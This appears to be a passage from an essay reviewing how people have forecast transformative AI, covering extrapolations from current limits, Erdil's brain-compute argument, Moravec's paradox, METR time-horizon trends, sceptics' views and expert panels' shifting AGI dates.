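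By November there was better evidence. Aaronson recalls a dinner on the 19th where someone asked whether AI would need several more years to prove the hypothesis. He replied that, given the October result, nobody should be sure of such things any more, and he woke up to the news of the proof. There were signs for Navier–Stokes too. *Navier--Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) contains notes on a June lecture by Javier Gómez-Serrano, who was working on the problem with DeepMind. The notes describe the problem as still open but report major conceptual progress in recent years. Partial results like these were a better guide to when a problem would be solved than its age or fame, though mathematicians often make partial progress for decades without reaching the goal.

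Several of the pessimists' points remain valid. The two-year rule was decisive for 2027. They were sensible to distrust company announcements, since Hassabis missed his deadline. The record of one solution in 25 years was a fair starting point, and it failed only because conditions changed.

The pessimists also made a mistake that had little to do with AI. They argued from what a typical Millennium problem requires, but a solution to any one of six problems would do. The answer therefore depended on how hard the easiest problem for AI turned out to be, in its easiest acceptable version. For Navier–Stokes, that was the version with an outside force.

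P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Yang–Mills mass gap were still open in late November. OpenAI's agents had also tried the open problems in September, but the researchers cut most of those attempts short. The two successes justify earlier forecasts for the other four, but they don't show how much earlier. P versus NP will probably stay open the longest, as Gasarch and the Metaculus forecasters thought, because the barrier theorems still rule out several families of methods.

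## Forecasts of transformative AI drawn from what AI cannot yet do

Many forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, start from what AI can't yet do. Their dates depend mostly on how fast the forecasters assume AI will gain those abilities.

### Hanson's straight line

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers what fraction of the way to human-level ability their own fields had come in the previous 20 years. Most answered less than 10%, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. Hanson assumed progress would continue at that rate, which put human-level AI a century or more away, as Erdil (2025) recounts in *What AI can currently do is not the story*.

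If a field covered a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same speed, the rest will take

20 × (1 − f) / f years

This is 380 years if f is 5%, and 180 years if f is 10%. The answers change a great deal if the field speeds up:

| Progress in the past 20 years | Constant speed | Speed grows by 2% a year | Speed grows by 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the way | 380 years | 108 years | 61 years |
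| 10% of the way | 180 years | 77 years | 47 years |

If progress continues at a constant speed, the forecast depends heavily on whether the researchers say 5% or 10%, but if the speed grows by 5% a year, the forecast depends mostly on that growth rate. Hanson had some evidence for a constant speed because he asked the researchers about acceleration, but those who had seen none in the past 20 years couldn't know whether the next 20 would be the same. Epoch AI has since found that progress sped up on three measures of AI ability. These mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and Epoch warns that other fields may not have sped up in the same way. If they haven't, AI won't reach human level in every field until the slowest ones get there, and Hanson's distant dates could still be right for those.

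An estimate such as "5% of the way" is also hard to interpret when nobody knows the route, and it may mostly reflect how unimpressive present systems seem.

### Frey, Osborne and the programmer's rules

In 2013, Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Erdil objects to their premise that what computers can do will "ultimately depend upon the ability of a programmer" to write rules for every contingency. Language models now do many tasks for which nobody wrote any rules, using internal computations that nobody fully understands. Defining success precisely still helps, but mainly because people can then train a model by rewarding it for good answers.

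Erdil's criticism is a little unfair, because Frey and Osborne went on to argue that machine learning was already extending automation to tasks without explicit rules. But they did base their ranking of jobs on what was difficult in 2013. They named three bottlenecks (perception and handling of objects, creative intelligence, and social intelligence) and rated jobs as safer from automation the more they depended on these. Image generators and language models eased the creative bottleneck within ten years.

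The physical bottleneck has held up better, and Frey and Osborne probably underestimated it. They gave landscaping and groundskeeping work a 95% chance of being automatable. Brooks (2017), a roboticist who once ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ridiculed a similar forecast, a chart in a news story that seemed to show the number of American grounds and maintenance workers falling from a million to 50,000 in 10 to 20 years. He pointed out that no robots were doing those jobs and that nobody had given a realistic demonstration of one. Nine years later, people still do most of that work.

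Erdil gives two more examples of people mistaking the AI of their day for AI in general. In the late 2010s some economists described AI as a technology for cheap prediction, which fitted the systems of 2012 to 2019 well but soon failed to cover models that wrote text and made pictures. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which didn't include answering questions, programming or mathematics. Erdil chose these cases because they look bad now, so there is selection bias.

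### Acemoglu's gain of under 1%

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation from rounded figures:

1. Language models could do or speed up about 20% of the work in the American economy, measured by wages.
2. Firms would save money by automating about 23% of that work.
3. On the automated work, labour costs would fall by 30%. Labour is about half of the total cost, so the total would fall by 15%.

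Multiplying the three gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

(Erdil himself gets 0.8%, because he treats a 15% fall in cost as a 17.6% rise in productivity.)

The 20% is the factor that holds present capability fixed. It comes from a 2023 study of what the large language models (LLMs) of the time, and software built on them, could help with. The 23% does something similar for costs, and comes from a study of computer vision, a different kind of AI. Erdil thinks the result is reasonable for a technology he describes as "LLMs, but better", but he expects the AI of the mid-2030s to do many things that present systems can't do at all.

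But correcting the first factor alone isn't enough to make AI transformative. If AI could help with every task but the other two factors stayed the same, the gain would still be only 3.5%. If AI could help with half of all work, firms found it worth automating 80% of that, and costs fell by 40%, the gain would be 16%. So the estimate is about as sensitive to costs and adoption as it is to ability. The formula also leaves out new goods and discoveries, which probably produced the largest gains from past technologies. Acemoglu's forecast runs to 2034, and his figure could turn out nearly right even if AI becomes far more capable than he assumed, because firms might be slow to use it.

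### Erdil's search for the brain's algorithm

Erdil accepts that trends work well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, and he proposes starting from the human brain. The brain proves that the task is possible, and it also gives a budget that should be enough to build a machine that can do it:

1. *Running the system.* The brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second.
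2. *Training it.* A person lives for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, which makes 10²⁴ operations.
3. *Data.* It should need no more than a person takes in over a lifetime.
4. *A learning algorithm.* This should take up much less than 100 megabytes, judging by the size of the genome. Evolution must have found it with much less than 10⁴⁵ operations, because physics limits how much useful computation could have taken place on Earth.

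By 2025 AI companies had enough computing power for the first two, and enough data for most tasks. Erdil concludes that they lack the algorithm. Nobody knows how much computation it will take to find, so he uses a log-uniform prior, which makes each power of ten equally likely. The range starts at what people have already spent, somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, and ends at 10⁴⁵. He expects the total spent to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which covers three powers of ten. Starting from 10³⁰, the chance of finding the algorithm is then

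3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He suggests halving this in case the model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure should be significantly higher, because engineers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power, which evolution couldn't easily do.

The unhalved 20% moves by different amounts depending on which bound changes:

| Already spent | Search needs at most 10³⁵ | At most 10⁴⁰ | At most 10⁴⁵ |
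|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 33% | 21% | 16% |
| 10³⁰ operations | 60% | 30% | 20% |

Erdil admits he is unsure of the lower bound, but it hardly matters given his upper bound. The upper bound matters much more, and his figure of 10⁴⁵ is a ceiling on the computation evolution could have used, not an estimate of what it used. In 2020 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that evolution used around 10⁴¹ operations, and using her figure as the upper bound would raise the 20% to 27%. People also understand something about what they are looking for, so they presumably search more efficiently than evolution did.

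An objection in the other direction is that AI companies use most of their computing power to train and run existing algorithms, which isn't obviously a search for new ones. If the computing power spent on actual search grows only tenfold by 2030, the chance falls from 20% to 7%. Reasonable-looking inputs therefore give anything from 7% to 60%, and the result is then halved without a calculation to support it.

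The estimate of the brain's speed matters less than one might expect. Even if the brain performs a hundred times as many operations per second as Erdil assumes, training would take 10²⁶ operations, which the largest training runs had passed by 2025.

Erdil advises forecasters to consider a task's intrinsic difficulty instead of what AI can do now. But people can rarely measure difficulty without assuming a method. On Rivest's imaginary machine, factoring the same number would take quadrillions of years with one algorithm and two months with another. The brain gives an upper limit on the computation needed to do what brains do, but that limit is 15 orders of magnitude above what people had used. Birds likewise showed Newcomb that flight was possible, but that didn't help him predict the date of the first aeroplane.

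Still, giving a wide range is more honest than giving a precise date here, and Erdil's method gives some weight to abilities that nobody has seen in a machine. Ray Kurzweil used a simpler version in 1999. He combined an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second with the falling price of computing, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. His date assumes that the algorithm will be ready by the time the hardware is.

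### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers often master tasks people find hard before tasks people find easy. They could already match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. People who list what AI can't do usually assume that it will learn the easier items first.

His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so the human brain does both very well, and people don't notice how much computation is involved. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and the brain does it slowly and badly, which is why algebra feels hard. The effort people feel therefore depends partly on how well their brains suit the task, and it is a poor guide to how hard the task would be for a machine.

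From this, Erdil predicts that AI will reach human level first where it has plenty of data and where the brain's own methods are least refined. The 2023 study behind Acemoglu's 20% figure treated a need for scientific skill as a sign that a job would resist automation. Erdil argued in March 2025 that it was a sign of the opposite, and the mathematical results of 2026 fit his view much better.

There is some recent data on the paradox. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 315 sets of questions that were meant to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Four people answered one question from each set, without a calculator or a search engine. The researchers discarded sets that people found hard or whose questions turned out to be flawed, and tested 18 AI models on the remaining 136:

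| Type of question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 76% | 98% |
| Vision | 84% | 83% |

The human figures come from all 315 sets, so only the rankings within each column can be compared. People did worst on mathematics and best on vision, and the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower types of question, the rank correlation between human and model performance was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

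Extra reasoning also helped mostly on tasks that people find hard. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered all four questions in a related set correctly on each of four attempts. Giving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon more reasoning time raised its score from 55% to 98% in mathematics but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

The exam isn't a fair test of the paradox in general, because the researchers kept only questions that reviewers considered easy for people and that at least one model got wrong. They left out everything that is easy for both people and models, like adding two small numbers, and everything that is hard for both, like proving a famous conjecture in 2020. Human difficulty predicts machine difficulty well on those tasks. The exam still shows that a task's difficulty for people can differ greatly from its difficulty for machines, which is a problem for anyone who uses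 human difficulty to rank the remaining tasks.

The current weakness in vision is also unlikely to be permanent. On the same strict measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31% in vision and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90%.

### What METR's time horizons measure

Trend forecasts avoid some of these problems, because they assume that AI will keep improving at some rate. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long the successful ones take. AI models then try the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

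chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model can work alone, and the model usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success on a particular two-hour task may also be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

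From 2019 the horizon doubled every six to seven months. In METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors wrote that this trend would reach tasks of 167 hours, a month of human work, in 2030. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Getting from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 more doublings, which would happen around September 2027 at the new rate and in the middle of 2028 at the old rate of seven months.

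The doubling time seems fairly reliable. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are much less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But that is only 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace it would move a forecast date by about four months.

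Each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily with length for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

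The experience of Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how hard it is to judge a trend from the latest point. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with error bars from 5 to 66 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original 24, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

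A more serious limit is that the tasks are self-contained, can be graded by a computer, and don't require knowing a project's history or working with colleagues. METR's January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Many jobs also require a success rate well above 50%.

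Models have done worse on METR's tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, though models are still worse at these than at tasks that are easy to score, and may be improving more slowly.

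*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-work horizons also double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 amounts to a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

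Even a perfect measurement of the trend wouldn't be enough to predict when transformative AI will arrive, because nobody knows what horizon is long enough or whether the doublings will keep getting faster. According to METR's January note, changing one parameter in a well-known model of AI timelines, the one for how much harder or easier each new doubling gets, moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is little data to set that parameter.

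### The sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s on, warned against assuming that a successful first step means the remaining steps will be similar. His brother Stuart compared this assumption to a monkey climbing a tree and counting that as progress towards the Moon. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, repeated the warning and argued that skill at narrow tasks may not lead to general intelligence, and that common sense was probably the missing part. Mitchell also cited Moravec's paradox, the idea that the abilities people take for granted may be the hardest to build, as a reason to expect a long wait.

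The warning is good and applies directly to time horizons, but it doesn't by itself support a late date, because the remaining work could still take little time. Dreyfus's own record supports both points. In 1965 he mocked the prediction that a computer would soon be world chess champion, and noted that no program could play even amateur chess. A program beat him two years later, but 30 more years passed before one beat the world champion. Kelly and colleagues also found some support for Mitchell. In 8% of wrong answers, models had accepted a false premise or given the standard solution to a familiar puzzle when the question had been changed. But the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try.

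Brooks has done more than most sceptics to make his views testable. His 2017 essay quotes Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and he has scored them every New Year's Day since. Many predict that something will not happen before a given year, a kind of forecast that most collections lack. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048, which is still open. He also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. On a plain reading, Waymo offered such a service to the public in San Francisco in 2024, although Brooks stresses how much people still help the cars remotely.

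One of his 2017 arguments relied on present difficulty. To show how far AI was from doing AI research, he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. This argument was soon outdated, because AI could write simple programs by 2023. His complaint about "magical" future technology has held up better. Nobody can test a claim that a future AI will have no limits, because nobody knows how the AI would work.

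Other sceptics accept that AI will improve quickly but expect its effects to arrive more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but gradually, as people adopted them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing fast. But they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and so will set the pace of its effects. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

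This argument applies directly to transformative AI, which is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. The argument is strongest where something outside the AI takes a fixed amount of time, such as waiting to see whether patients survive, and weaker where the delay comes from rules or habits, which can change. In 2020, governments and companies compressed years of vaccine development into months when they had a strong enough reason. Kapoor and colleagues agree that institutions can be reformed and want to help reform them, so their claim is more about where the bottleneck is than how long it will last.

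They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. That is good evidence about what AI can do in 2026, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

### How the expert panel's dates moved

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the LEAP panel, whose forecasts about the Millennium problems underestimated AI's ability, predicted when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the professional.

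The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047. People often quote "2050" without the condition. With the 80% factored in, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by around 2057.

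The panel had given no earlier AGI dates for comparison, but in the summer of 2025 it had rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. On that scale, 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases were small, and about three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

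The panel's shorter-range forecasts suggest that it expected AI progress to slow. The median expert thought models would first succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. While the survey was still open, METR measured an 80% success rate on tasks of just over three hours. Going from three hours to eight requires about 1.4 doublings of task length, or ten months even at the slower historical rate.

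An earlier round of forecasts had also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% a few weeks later, soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the jump was smaller than it looked, because 33% meant solving five problems out of 15, and earlier models had together already solved three of them. Even so, the score came nearly five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

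Other forecasters changed their AGI dates more often. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked the forecasts of a group of well-known individuals and the Metaculus community. During 2025, only one of them moved their date earlier, and several moved theirs later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. These dates probably followed the latest models quite closely, like the surveyed researchers' dates after ChatGPT came out.
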